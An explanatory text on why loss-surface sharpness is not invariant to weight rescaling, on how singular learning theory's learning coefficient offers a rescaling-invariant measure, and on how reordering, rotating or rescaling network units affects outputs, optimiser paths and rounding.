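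Researchers have long suspected that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. Suppose the network is y = v·w·x, the target is 6x, and the loss is half the squared error at x = 1. The greatest curvature at any minimum is then w² + v². This is 12 when w = v = 2.45, 19.2 when w = 4.14 and v = 1.45, and 3,600 when w = 60 and v = 0.1. All three networks compute 6x, so this sharpness cannot explain how well they generalise.

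Rotation turns the directions in which the loss surface curves but does not change how sharply it curves along each one, just as turning a bowl does not make it steeper.

Sharpness still affects how a network responds to further training. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the steepest curvature there is below 2/η, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.125 the limit is 16, so the first of the three networks would stay at its minimum, but after a slight disturbance, training would move the other two away from theirs.

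Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that rescaling does not affect. Instead of the steepness at one point, it uses the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted it to single trained networks. For ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this rule fails for neural networks. In the two-weight example, the minima form a curve, and the region around it has a width proportional to √ε. So λ is 1/2, although half the number of weights is 1.

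A smooth invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a limited factor. That changes the constant c but not the exponent, so λ is the same at w = v = 2.45 and at w = 60, v = 0.1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites the proof for the general case. The learning coefficient λ is therefore a coordinate-free property of the loss surface. It measures how much room there is around a solution, not the distances between representations. Two settings with the same function can have different coefficients if no smooth invertible change of coordinates connects their surroundings, so the function alone does not determine the coefficient.

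### Reordering, rotation and rescaling compared

Reordering the hidden units is the mildest of the three changes. It is an orthogonal transformation, so it preserves angles, and gradient descent follows the same path with the weights reordered. Adam does too, because it handles each weight separately. Singh notes that sign flips don't disrupt Adam either, because it squares the gradients. Reordering doesn't affect the result of rounding each number separately, but when groups of numbers share a step size, it can change which numbers are grouped together.

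Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the path of gradient descent for the reason given above. It also changes the path of Adam, whose first step moves a weight by the learning rate η whether or not the weight has been tripled. A tripled weight would have to move by 3η to preserve the scaling. Rescaling does not change the relative values of the unit's incoming weights after rounding if those weights have their own rounding step size. The outgoing weights usually share a step size with those of other units, so they may round differently.

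In the table, "same path" means that the two networks continue to compute the same function as training goes on.

| | Reordering hidden units | Rotating the residual stream | Rescaling a ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | Same | Same, if the network uses RMSNorm with merged gains, or LayerNorm after conversion | Same, if the factor is positive |
| Angles among representations | Same | Same | Generally different |
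| Path of gradient descent | Same | Same, if no gains are trained separately | Different |
| Path of Adam | Same | Different, unless the rotation only reorders axes and flips signs | Different |
| Outputs after rounding | Same, if the same numbers still share each step size | Generally different | Generally different, unless each unit has its own step size for incoming weights, outgoing weights and activation |
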